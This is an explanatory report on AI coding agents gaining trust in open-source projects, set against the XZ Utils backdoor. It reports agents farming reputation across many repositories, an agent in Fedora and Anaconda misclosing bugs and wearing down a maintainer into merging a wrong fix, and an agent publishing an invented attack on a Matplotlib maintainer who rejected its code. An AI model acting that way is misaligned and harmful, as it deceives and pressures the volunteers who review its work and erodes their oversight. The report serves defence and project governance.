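# AI Coding Agents with Maintainer Rights: Earned Trust, the XZ Pattern and Ways to Limit the Risk

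## How a contributor gains maintainer rights, and how XZ Utils was compromised

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Volunteers write much of it on public sites such as GitHub, and most of the software industry builds on it. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. Each project has one or more maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and usually to publish the versions that others install. Most maintainers gained this authority gradually, by contributing to the project until the existing maintainers trusted their work.

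AI coding agents now contribute to the same projects. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work over many steps, such as editing files, running tests and proposing changes. It acts for an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and sets its instructions. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports more than 320,000 commits (recorded sets of code changes) a month that carry an agent's mark, in data up to April 2026. An agent could build up in weeks a record that takes a volunteer years, and projects then have to decide whether that record should count for as much. The attack on XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools that many Linux systems include, shows how trust based on such a record can be abused. Someone spent more than two years as a helpful contributor, gained control of the project's releases and used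 them to ship a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that installed them.

### From pull request to release

A newcomer to a project on GitHub copies the code, changes the copy and submits the change as a pull request. Reviewers read the change and may ask for alterations. When a maintainer is satisfied, he or she merges it into the project's code. Later, a maintainer gathers the merged changes into a numbered release and publishes it, often as an archive file. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their own packages from releases, and most users get the software from those packages without looking at the project's code.

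Each step requires different rights. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, each including the rights of the one before it.

| Role | Main rights it adds |
|---|---|
| Read | Report problems, propose changes from a copy, comment on the changes of others |
| Triage | Label, assign and close reports and pull requests; ask people for reviews |
| Write | Merge changes, give approvals that count, create releases, publish packages, edit automated workflows |
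| Maintain | Push to branches that have extra protection; configure how merges work and where the project's website is published from |
| Admin | Grant and remove access, change the protection rules, merge without an approving review, delete or transfer the project |

Commit rights let a person change the code directly or merge other people's changes. Release rights let a person build and publish the version that users install. Projects often grant these at separate stages, as trust in a contributor grows, but GitHub's write role combines them. Someone given that role to merge routine fixes can also approve other people's work and create a release, unless the project sets further limits. An admin can also change the rules that everyone else must follow.

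Larger organisations add a formal ladder to these technical roles. The Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF contributor ladder* describes how a user becomes a contributor, then perhaps a committer with direct access to the code, then a member of the committee that steers the project and chooses new committers. Some Apache projects have a second committer review a change before it goes in, while others let committers make the change first and review it afterwards. Slides from ApacheCon's *Why Is It So Hard* describe votes on new committers and on releases, which pass with at least three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against.

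Most projects have nothing so explicit. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, searched 8,000 popular GitHub projects for governance files and found them in 72, of which 54 had any content. Some of the others may keep their rules under another file name or on a website. Even in the written rules, the same title came with different duties in different projects, so an outsider has to look at a maintainer's permissions to know what that person can do.

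### Why projects promote people on their record

A volunteer project cannot hire people through interviews and employment contracts. It often has no money, and its maintainers have more work than time. But it does have a public history of each contributor's work and conduct. The Apache Software Foundation's *Briefing* on its way of working makes it a principle that influence rests on merit earned in public. Merit belongs to the individual, does not expire and does not carry over from one project to another.

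*How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?* (2024) lists criteria beyond code contributions, including a good understanding of the whole project and willingness to answer users' questions and guide newcomers. Some communities also consider a candidate's employer, and one participant in the study mentioned employment at a company with a history of contributing to Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. Much of the evidence about a candidate comes from code review. According to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026), discussion of a pull request lets maintainers assess a contributor's technical judgment, responsiveness and fit with the project, and lets the contributor learn how the project works.

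Gaining maintainer rights this way is becoming harder. Maintainers who use AI agents can now often write a change faster than they can review an equivalent one from outside, and *Open Source Stewardship Communities* gives examples of projects that have closed public pull requests or now require approval for them. Ghostty, for example, accepts code only from contributors someone has vouched for.

Promoting contributors on their record gives overworked maintainers help from people who already know the code, and it lets strangers become maintainers without connections or credentials. But someone acting in bad faith can follow the same advice as an honest contributor. The Apache Software Foundation says that every recommendation in its advice to would-be committers assumes the reader is acting in good faith.

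### The XZ Utils attack, 2021 to 2024

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and in practice alone. Contributors sent changes as patches to a mailing list, an older equivalent of the pull request. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch, a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Collin merged the first commit under one of Jia Tan's addresses on 7 February 2022, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

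The pressure on Collin began in April 2022, when a person signing as Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer. Both wrote throughout June that the project was stagnating and that Collin should hand it over. Collin replied on 8 June that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project, and reminded them that it was an unpaid hobby. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

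Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, false accounts that pose as independent people. Cox relays an observation by the journalist Brian Krebs that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux also examined the other accounts around the project and found suspicious patterns but no direct links. It is also unclear how much the pressure achieved, because Jia Tan's useful work was itself a reason to offer a bigger role. Collin had said as early as 19 May that Jia Tan might get one, explaining that Jia Tan had been helping him while his own time was short.

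The rights came over the following months:

- On 28 October 2022 Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub.
- On 30 November Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with one that reached them both.
- On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, the first public proof of commit rights.
- On 18 March 2023 Jia Tan built and published version 5.4.2, the first release under that name.

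These dates come from Cox. Przymus and Durieux put Jia Tan's first release earlier, on 13 December 2022. They also say Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation that month, whereas Cox says Jia Tan joined it in October. Cox's date for the first release is easier to check because he gives the version number and places it after the last release Collin built himself, which was in January 2023. In both accounts, Jia Tan went from first patch to release rights in less than a year and a half.

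For most of the next year Jia Tan did the work of a maintainer. Przymus and Durieux sorted every changed line by type and found more lines of documentation and translation than of source code, work that kept the account busy and attracted little scrutiny. Collin later reviewed the commits one by one on Tukaani, the project's own site, and marked the great majority as fine. Several had small, ordinary bugs. He recalls sometimes accepting a change he did not much like because Jia Tan kept insisting. The first commit he identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024.

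On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository inside files that looked like test data, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. On systems that met its conditions, the backdoor let an attacker run commands through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, without logging in. By 4 March, a flaw in the backdoor was causing errors that developers at Red Hat's distributions saw in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan committed a fake fix as a distraction, then replaced the doctored test files, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor, came out on 9 March.

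No check within the project caught the backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it by accident. Logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time, and he traced the cause to XZ. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without. He warned Debian and a private security list on 28 March and published his findings the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, the two backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of the backdoor being used.

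### Why release rights mattered

The backdoor had two parts. Most of the code sat in the public repository, disguised as test files. Such files are normal for a compression library, which needs damaged and unusual archives to test against, and nobody can read them line by line. A modified build script activated the code. Freund wrote that this script was "*solely in the distributed tarballs*", the archives that Jia Tan built by hand for each release. Anyone who compared the archive with the repository would have found an extra file, but release archives of this kind routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so it would not have looked suspicious.

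In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both archives and that the trigger was never in the code history. He also states that only he had access to the project's main website and original code server, while Jia Tan could access only what GitHub hosted, including one subdomain. This restriction did not prevent the compromise, because the release went out through the GitHub-hosted part of the project, which Jia Tan controlled.

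Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan does not appear to have exploited write access to the repository in the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the eight malicious commits their paper counts. Those commits carried most of the payload. On LWN, a Linux news site, the reader jafd (2025), in *silly premise*, saw the power to publish releases as the turning point, since people who built from the repository did not get the backdoor. Another reader, zwol, replied that with one exhausted maintainer grateful for any help, the attack might have worked just as well with everything in the repository. Both can be right, because release rights let this attacker use the release archive, which few people inspected, but a project that closes off that route (by having an automated system build the archive from public code, for instance) still depends on somebody reading what goes into the code.

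### The stages of the XZ pattern

Without its technical detail, the case comes down to four stages:

1. Useful work: a newcomer does things that the project needs, and does them well enough that most hold up even in hindsight.
2. Wider rights: on the strength of that record, the project lets the newcomer merge changes and then publish releases.
3. Weaker checks: other people look less closely at what the newcomer does, or the newcomer takes over the checks.
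4. Harmful change: the newcomer uses the rights to deliver something that would not have got through at the start.

The third stage is the hardest to see in the record of events because no one ever decided on it. Two days after the first release in their name, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service for open-source projects, to receive its reports. In July 2023 Jia Tan changed that service's test builds to turn off a feature that the backdoor would later rely on. Cox notes that this second change may have been innocent. Collin says in his review that he never looked at the directory that holds the project's GitHub settings. By early 2024 Jia Tan was writing the changes and also building and signing the archive.

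The list omits sock puppets because they helped the second stage along but were not necessary to it. They also appear in cases where nobody is promoted to maintainer. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* describes an episode at F-Droid, an app store for Android, about three years before the XZ compromise came to light. A new contributor pressed for months for a change to the search function, and unfamiliar accounts joined in. Hans-Christoph Steiner, a longtime F-Droid developer, held out until he could audit the code and found that it would have opened a security hole. He was unsure at the time whether it was an attack or carelessness. The contributor could not merge code, so the change needed someone else's review, which stopped it.

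The pattern can also occur without a plan from the first day. Jia Tan very likely had one, but the same stages would appear if an honest contributor turned malicious in the third year, or if someone stole the account just before the fourth stage. A project that looks only at an account's history could not tell these cases apart beforehand, and AI agents make it harder to know who or what is behind an account.

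### How an agent can appear in a project

An agent identity is the account and credentials under which an agent acts. The model behind it can change while the account, its history and its rights stay the same. Agents appear in projects under four kinds of identity, and each kind affects differently how an agent gains rights.

An operator may register a separate account for an agent, and the account may look much like any other contributor's. The agent's accepted changes then build up under one name. If the maintainers give the account commit rights because of that record, the agent has earned them in the same sense that Jia Tan did.

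A declared bot is an account that the platform labels as automated, such as devin-ai-integration[bot], which belongs to the coding agent Devin. Reviewers can see that they are dealing with a bot, but its record may not belong to any one operator. Khosravani and Mockus attribute 1,127,201 commits in 85,739 projects to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, in data that run to late 2025. A history of that size combines tasks set by a great many people, so a good average is weak evidence about the next person's instructions.

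Many agents have no account and work through a developer's. The agent runs on the developer's computer and uses the credentials stored there, so its changes appear under the developer's name. Some tools add a line that names the agent as co-author, and others leave no mark. Public records therefore miss much of what agents do. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when they searched by the agent's own account address. Also searching for signatures in commit messages brought the total to 850,157, so the account search had caught only 3.3% of the commits found. The true number is higher by an unknown amount.

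Agents' commits can go unlabelled without anyone meaning to hide them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Early on, the agents inherited the Git credentials on the developers' machines, and nothing marked their commits as the work of an agent. The team later set up separate bot identities and co-author lines. Of the 2,778 commits, 788 name an agent in some way, and the labels don't show how many of the rest came from people and how many from agents.

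Outside observers tend to count accounts as human unless they are marked as agents or bots. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026), for example, first identifies known agent accounts, then bots, and classes all remaining accounts as human. *AgenTag* (2026) tries to do better by recognising agents from the way they write and describe changes, because an ordinary developer account doesn't show whether an agent is using it.

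In this arrangement, the project gives rights to a person, who lends them to the agent, perhaps without telling anyone. If that person is a maintainer, the agent can merge and publish from its first day with no track record. The developer also gets the credit for the agent's work and may advance in the project because of it. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the individual, so that nobody builds up trust they have not earned, but this would require the tool's involvement to be visible.

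Finally, an agent may act under a stolen account. Whoever takes over a maintainer's credentials gets the maintainer's rights at once, without years of useful work. This possibility came up in the first days after Freund's disclosure. Freund considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's system but thought this less likely, because Jia Tan had discussed the false "fixes" on several mailing lists. On a Fedora list, Björn Persson pointed out that Fedora's package had carried Jia Tan's public signing key since May 2023, so either the attacker had prepared for a long time or someone had stolen an honest developer's key and other credentials. The signature on the archive was valid in both cases, because it showed which key had signed the release but not who had used the key.

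## The view that AI agents are repeating the XZ pattern

In the first half of 2026, several people who work on open-source software warned that AI agents could now do in weeks what had taken Jia Tan years. Socket, a developer security company, warned in February about an agent that called itself Kai Gritun. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, the installer for the Linux distribution Fedora, made the comparison more cautiously in May, after an agent got changes into the installer. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), applied the warning to open source as a whole.

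Proponents of this view all argue that the time and money needed to earn trust have limited attackers. Few can prepare for as long as Jia Tan did, so the slow process of earning trust protected projects that had little other protection. If an agent can build a credible record quickly and cheaply, many more people can try.

### Why a reputation may now cost less

People were inflating their reputations on GitHub before coding agents could do it for them. In June 2024, three months after the XZ backdoor came to light, *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) relayed an OpenSSF warning about accounts that approved or commented on long-closed pull requests. This made strangers look like contributors to well-known software. Pursell listed the practice as active but its use in attacks as unknown. The deception was also easy to detect, because anyone who opened the old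 pull requests could see that the account had contributed nothing.

In September 2025 the LWN reader chris_se (2025), in *"AI" alarmism*, agreed with another reader who doubted that a language model could write even one solid commit, and judged the models very far from being able to carry out an attack like the one on XZ Utils. In chris_se's view, an attacker would do better to use them to send maintainers a stream of poor contributions that took time to reject. By the following spring agents were landing hundreds of thousands of commits each month, so the doubt about single commits now looks mistaken.

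The remark about wasted time has held up better. In March 2026 maintainers told Axios that agents were filling their inboxes with security reports that lacked detail and described no real error (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, had to review 30 vulnerabilities flagged by an advanced model to find four that were legitimate, according to Techzine, a technology news site.

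Robinson bases his version of the argument on this difference in effort. Techzine reports that he said at the KubeCon conference that his team had seen the XZ approach again on other projects, where someone submits a problematic patch and a group of sock puppets endorses it in the comments. Language models have made sock puppets easy to create, but checking whether a contributor is genuine takes a maintainer as much work as before, or more, and an exhausted volunteer may accept a malicious change. Robinson predicted a major AI-driven attack on open-source infrastructure before the end of 2026. Techzine doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't judge how closely these cases resemble XZ Utils or whether agents were involved.

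The number of attempts matters more than the speed of each one. Jia Tan worked mainly on one project, but someone with an agent can approach a hundred at once and loses little if ninety-nine reject the agent. Such an attacker doesn't have to be as patient or skilled as Jia Tan, because one maintainer as overworked and grateful for help as Lasse Collin might be enough.

### Kai Gritun, February 2026

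In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, a Socket engineer who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from a sender who gave the name Kai Gritun and claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the sender mentioned "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular open-source program for running personal AI agents. The sender offered to take on open problems in PouchDB and added, "Happy to start small to prove quality."

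The account behind the name was created on 1 February. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, Gooding reported for Socket in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*. Its GitHub profile did not mention that it was an agent, and Lawson found out only because of the email. The projects that merged its changes include Nx, a development tool, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of automated checks for JavaScript code. According to Apostol, in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, the code met the reviewers' standards and the agent discussed improvements with them. The email's technical headers listed the sending machine as a "Mac-mini", a small consumer computer. If the agent also ran on that machine, the campaign needed very little equipment.

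It is less clear how many of the 103 pull requests the projects accepted. CSO Online reports that they resulted in 23 commits across 22 projects, which would be a success rate of about 22% if each commit were a merged pull request. But one pull request can contain several commits, and an author can also commit to a copy that no project ever merges. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the agent's claim in its email that OpenClaw alone had merged at least six of its pull requests. If 22 projects share 23 commits, none can have more than two. CSO Online's list of important projects also mixes accepted changes with others still under consideration. The published accounts support no more than several merges, including ones in Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn.

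The merges in OpenClaw are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because an accepted change may owe a good deal to the maintainer who accepted it. In an interview that GitHub published, the project's maintainers describe looking for promising ideas in imperfect contributions and then helping to refine, rewrite or finish them. One of them, Vincent Koc, says that many of the first-time pull requests they merged came from people who aren't developers.

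Socket calls what the account did reputation farming, meaning activity intended to make it look trustworthy. It does not accuse the agent of planning an attack. Socket argues that whether this agent has malicious instructions is "almost beside the point", because "trust can be accumulated quickly and converted into influence or revenue". Of the two, the account has only been seen pursuing revenue. It advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw and took payment in cryptocurrency, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to collect merges in famous projects. Socket also has a commercial interest in warning about the software supply chain, though the activity it describes took place in public.

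Kai Gritun's record was also very different from Jia Tan's. Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, so at least 87 of those repositories received exactly one. Maintainers there could judge the code, but they saw too little of the contributor to judge the other things communities consider before granting commit rights.

Lawson's email shows how such a thin record might still count. The agent cited its merges in one project as a reference for the next, and a busy maintainer might well accept that without checking. Eugene Neelou, head of AI security at Wallarm, told CSO Online that once contribution and reputation building can be automated, the target of attack shifts from a project's code to its governance. He expects projects to struggle if they rely on informal trust and a maintainer's intuition.

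### Fedora and Anaconda, April to May 2026

The agent in the Fedora case acted partly through a long-standing account. The user nathan95 had been active in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, since at least 2016 and in project discussions since at least 2018. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an LWN article, describes him as not particularly active but clearly a contributor from before AI agents.

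On 7 April 2026 the account changed the severity and priority of a bug with no obvious justification. On 12 May it assigned a bug to itself for the first time, and suspicious activity was regular from then on. Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, went through the account's history and wrote to its owner on 27 May, copying in two project lists. His message on Fedora's mailing list assumed that the owner was running an agent with good intentions and too little supervision. It made four complaints:

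- The account had assigned dozens of bugs to itself in packages that it did not maintain and so could not fix.
- It had closed bugs as soon as it sent a fix to the upstream project (the project from which Fedora takes the code) or as soon as that project merged one, although Fedora's users did not yet have the fix.
- It had closed other reports as not being bugs, with generated comments that sometimes only repeated the report. In one case it blamed the firmware with complete confidence and told the reporter to install a driver, advice that Williamson considered difficult to follow and possibly harmful.
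- It had submitted incorrect fixes and met objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

The last complaint was about the Anaconda installer. A GitHub account called nathan9513-aps had sent its developers a pull request presented as a fix for a bug that made installation fail. But the change instead made the installer keep a certain kernel option on the installed system if the user had started the installer with it. Eric Sandeen, another developer on the list, checked the kernel's code and found that the option only produced a warning by default. He could find no explanation for the claim about avoiding a crash other than a hallucination.

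Kolman said the Anaconda team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from "what initially looked like a new eager contributor". After a while something seemed off, but every reply was plausible, and the contributor never argued or ignored a question. On 28 May Kolman reported that the team had reversed the change. He then checked the releases and found that two of the contributor's pull requests had gone out in Anaconda 45.5 two days earlier. He suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution and making a new one the next day.

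The agent did not need release rights for its changes to reach a release. *Rawhide release & package build*, Anaconda's guide to publishing versions for Fedora's development edition, describes how a developer starts an automated process that builds the release from merged code. The release therefore includes any changes that maintainers have accepted by then.

Meanwhile the question of who was behind the agent had become harder. Later on 27 May the owner told Williamson privately that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had not been running the AI system. A message to the list under his name repeated this and said he had regained his accounts. It also gave a GitHub address as his official one and announced that he would mark anything he had personally verified with the word "NATCIOS". Williamson noticed that the GitHub account was an hour old. The new emails did not read like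 the owner's earlier ones and had different technical headers, and he suspected that a language model had written them or helped to. On Fedora's mailing list he set out three possibilities:

1. The owner was telling the truth. Someone had used his credentials to run the agent, and he was now back in control.
2. Nobody had taken over the accounts, and the owner had been running the agent all along.
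3. The emails came from an attacker who still controlled the owner's mailbox and other accounts.

Williamson wrote that he did not know which was true and did not feel qualified to decide. Some later reports were less careful. It's FOSS, for example, presents the hijacking as fact.

He also traced the activity beyond Fedora. A second GitHub account, leurus27-boop, had sent pull requests to a command-line tool for openSUSE's build service and to lxqt-policykit, which gives a desktop's administration tools the extra privileges they need. He also found a linked account on the KDE desktop project's site, and warned the maintainers who had received changes. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora contributor, removed nathan95 from all its groups so that it could no longer reassign or close other people's bugs. In a follow-up, Williamson stressed that nothing he had found so far looked outright malicious.

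That was an interim judgment. He had reviewed the year's Bugzilla activity and the changes linked to it, but not everything the accounts had done elsewhere. The nathan9513-aps account has since disappeared from GitHub, where its comments now appear under a placeholder name, and LWN considers a full reconstruction difficult or impossible. Its June article called the motive a mystery. As far as is publicly known, nobody has since identified who ran the agent or found a harmful change from Kai Gritun.

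### How far the two cases match the XZ pattern

| Stage of the XZ pattern | Kai Gritun | Fedora and Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Yes, in part: several accepted changes, spread thinly over many projects | Little: some accepted changes, at least one of which did not fix the bug it named |
| Wider rights | None known | None granted to the agent; it used an old account's rights to edit bug reports |
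| Weaker checks | No sign of this | Yes, briefly: a maintainer gave in after repeated replies |
| Harmful change | None known | None found; the team reversed the Anaconda change as a precaution |

Neither agent is known to have received commit or release rights, and Fedora's rules would have made that difficult. According to an earlier LWN article, anyone may propose a change to a Fedora package, but only its maintainers and a group called "provenpackagers" can commit it. A packager needs at least three votes in favour and none against to join that group, which had 156 of Fedora's 2,072 packagers at the time of the article.

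In Bugzilla, the agent used rights that a person had built up over a decade. Someone took over those rights if the owner's account is true, or the owner lent them if Williamson's second possibility is right. Either way, the agent did not earn them, so this part of the case does not show whether reputation has become easy to build. The Anaconda pull requests came from a separate GitHub account that Kolman's team took for a newcomer's, so the old Bugzilla history does not seem to have helped the agent there. If the agent was building trust anywhere in this case, it was with the Anaconda team.

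The check also failed in a different way. At XZ Utils, other people looked less closely because Jia Tan had been right so often and had taken over much of the checking. The Anaconda maintainer had doubts and raised them, but plausible replies kept coming, and producing another answer took less effort than refuting one. This is closer to the F-Droid episode, except that F-Droid's developer held out. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the user bawolff found this exchange one of the most shocking parts of the story, because in the projects bawolff knows, someone who tries to overwhelm a maintainer gets banned.

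The Anaconda case supports Robinson's argument about exhaustion better than Socket's argument about reputation, because the agent had little reputation when it got a change into a release. This is no less worrying for a project, but it calls for a different defence. A stricter policy on promotions would not have stopped the change, because someone else merged it.

*The Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI*, an essay about the Fedora case, compares it more directly with XZ: "Different intent. Same trust-building shape." It puts the human effort at two and a half years and the agent's at days. This overstates the agent's success, because its suspicious activity in Fedora lasted seven weeks, from 7 April to 27 May, and ended when the project removed the agent's rights and reversed its work. Jia Tan's reputation held for two years with the person who knew the code best. Nobody has established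 that the intent was different either, since Williamson left open who was acting and why.

Taking over an account may also be easier for an attacker who wants to publish malicious code in Fedora. As long as a password is enough to obtain a packager's rights, an attacker has little reason to spend even a few weeks farming a reputation. In June the case revived an argument on Fedora's mailing list about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Daniel Berrangé recalled that the project had last discussed making it compulsory after the XZ attack, and that the only result he remembered was a sentence in the documentation saying provenpackagers "should" use it. Michael Catanzaro, who did not use it for his Fedora account, wrote that anyone who compromised a packager could push malware more or less directly to users. Another developer pointed out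 that Bugzilla and GitHub have separate logins, so a rule for Fedora accounts might not have prevented this incident.

### Whether preparation for an attack would look the same

Kolman knew that nobody had found an attack, but he argued that the preparatory phase of a real one could look very similar, as it had at XZ Utils. Changes that look harmless individually might also do damage in combination. He said an automated attempt at an XZ-style compromise might look much like what his team had just been through, though he was "not saying this was it".

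This is a fair answer to anyone who takes the lack of malicious code as proof that nothing is wrong. For most of Jia Tan's time at XZ Utils, a reviewer would have found nothing malicious either. But an honest newcomer's first months look the same, and honest newcomers far outnumber attackers, so the resemblance is no reason to think that this particular agent was preparing an attack. It does mean that the project cannot tell from the contributions alone whether the agent was doing so.

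Some of the Fedora agent's behavior also fits badly with a patient attack. It reassigned dozens of other people's bugs and closed reports with comments that the reporters could see were wrong. Such behavior quickly attracts a quality assurance team's attention, whereas Jia Tan's routine work had attracted very little. Still, an incompetent attacker might behave this way, and so might one trying to wear people down, a possibility chris_se had raised months before.

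Readers of the LWN article were divided in the same way on Hacker News. The user marcus_holmes called the case an early experiment in carrying out an XZ attack with an agent, then conceded that it could have been incompetence but proposed treating it as an attempted attack anyway. Another, jdub, suspected "garden variety disrespectful behaviour". A third, blop, took comfort in thinking that language models are not yet mature enough to pursue a long-term plan undetected. WolfCop replied that this could just be the one that was caught. WolfCop has a point, because an agent that did this well would not have become a news story. The public cases are therefore little help in estimating how many others there are, and they don't prove that any exist.

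Agents sometimes behave this way without any plan behind them. Earlier in 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an angry blog post after the maintainers of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected its pull request. Its operator later came forward, and The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* prints the explanation. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, gave it very little day-to-day guidance and thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment". To the maintainers, that agent too was a stranger that offered code and complained when they rejected it. They learned why it had been set up because the operator chose to tell them. In the Fedora case, nobody has given an explanation that Williamson could confirm.

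## The view that only accountable people should hold maintainer rights

Some maintainers would refuse an agent commit rights even if they knew its operator meant well. They think these rights belong with a person who can answer for using them, and that an agent cannot do so however good its code is. Several large projects base their rules for AI contributions on this idea, though they wrote the rules mainly to save reviewers' time and settle licensing questions, and few of the rules mention promotion to maintainer.

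### Why accountability matters for promotion

Maintainers who promote a contributor are trusting that person's future changes. Past changes are some evidence about future ones, but maintainers also rely on being able to question the contributor. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to be "able to answer questions about their work" during review. Someone who can explain why a change works can probably also fix it when it breaks.

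A person who abuses commit rights also loses their standing in the project, which can take years to build, and often the respect of colleagues and employers. If an agent abuses those rights, its operator can quickly register a new account, and an operator nobody can identify loses only the old one.

A human maintainer who publishes a harmful release can also explain afterwards what happened, help fix it and, in a serious case, face an employer or a court. An agent may keep no record of why it made the change, and its operator may have replaced the model behind the account by then.

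Proponents conclude that maintainer rights should go to a named person who understands the changes made using those rights. An agent may write the code, but the person decides what goes in and takes the blame if it does harm. LWN's *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* reports a related point from Jef Spaleta, who leads the Fedora project. He said there was no workable way yet for a non-deterministic system, one that can respond differently to the same input, to establish the trust that a human can in Fedora.

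The point about questioning is the weakest part of the argument. Agents answer questions readily, and the contributor to Anaconda never ignored one, but the answers helped a wrong fix get through. The points about loss and later responsibility don't depend on skill, so they would still apply to an agent that wrote better code than any maintainer. They do depend on the operator being out of reach, because an operator whom the project can identify and hold responsible has something to lose.

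### The Matplotlib case, February 2026

The case of MJ Rathbun shows what happens when nobody knows who operates an agent. The agent sent Matplotlib a small performance improvement for an issue labelled "good first issue", the project's label for tasks suited to newcomers. Matplotlib already required a human who could show that they understood any new code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request and considered this routine.

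The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh and the advice "Judge the code, not the coder." According to Shambaugh, it had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition. It later apologised but kept sending pull requests to other projects.

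Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch. He wrote that this person was in theory responsible for what it did, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer an agent runs on. The operator came forward anonymously some days later. The operator's statement on The Shamblog describes an agent that ran on a separate virtual machine, had its own accounts, and used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

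The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. In the statement, the operator did not explain why the agent ran for another six days. The file that defined the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God". The operator did not know when some of these lines were added, because the agent could edit the file itself.

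Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates based on GitHub activity, the style of the texts and a statement that nobody can verify.

Which of these is true makes little difference to accountability. Matplotlib could reject the code, and it never gave the agent any rights to abuse. But neither Shambaugh nor the project could impose a consequence on the person behind the agent, who remains anonymous and could start another one tomorrow. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports Shambaugh's similar worry that agents separate actions from their consequences. A person can also publish an anonymous attack, but the operator's account, if true, describes a less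 familiar case in which someone set up the conditions for an attack and took no interest in whether one happened.

### What the projects require

The table compares five sets of rules: Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, LLVM's policy on AI tools, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), and the Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*. The Apache text is still under review and not yet official guidance.

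| Project | What an agent may not do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project" is unacceptable | "the resulting contribution is the responsibility of the contributor" |
| LLVM | The policy "bans agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval" | "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions" |
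| Linux kernel | "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" | The human submitter takes "full responsibility for the contribution" |
| Fedora | AI may help reviewers but may not make the final decision on a contribution | "You MUST take the responsibility for your contribution" |
| Apache (draft) | "Do not self-merge even where you have permission to" | "A named person merges or posts it" |

All five put a person between the agent and the project, but at different points. Matplotlib does so earliest, by barring agents from even opening or commenting on reports. NumPy's *AI Policy* similarly bars agents from submitting pull requests on their own. The kernel's rule applies to the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The kernel's developers hold that only humans can legally certify this. The same document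 makes the human responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, but the line is not evidence that anyone has done so.

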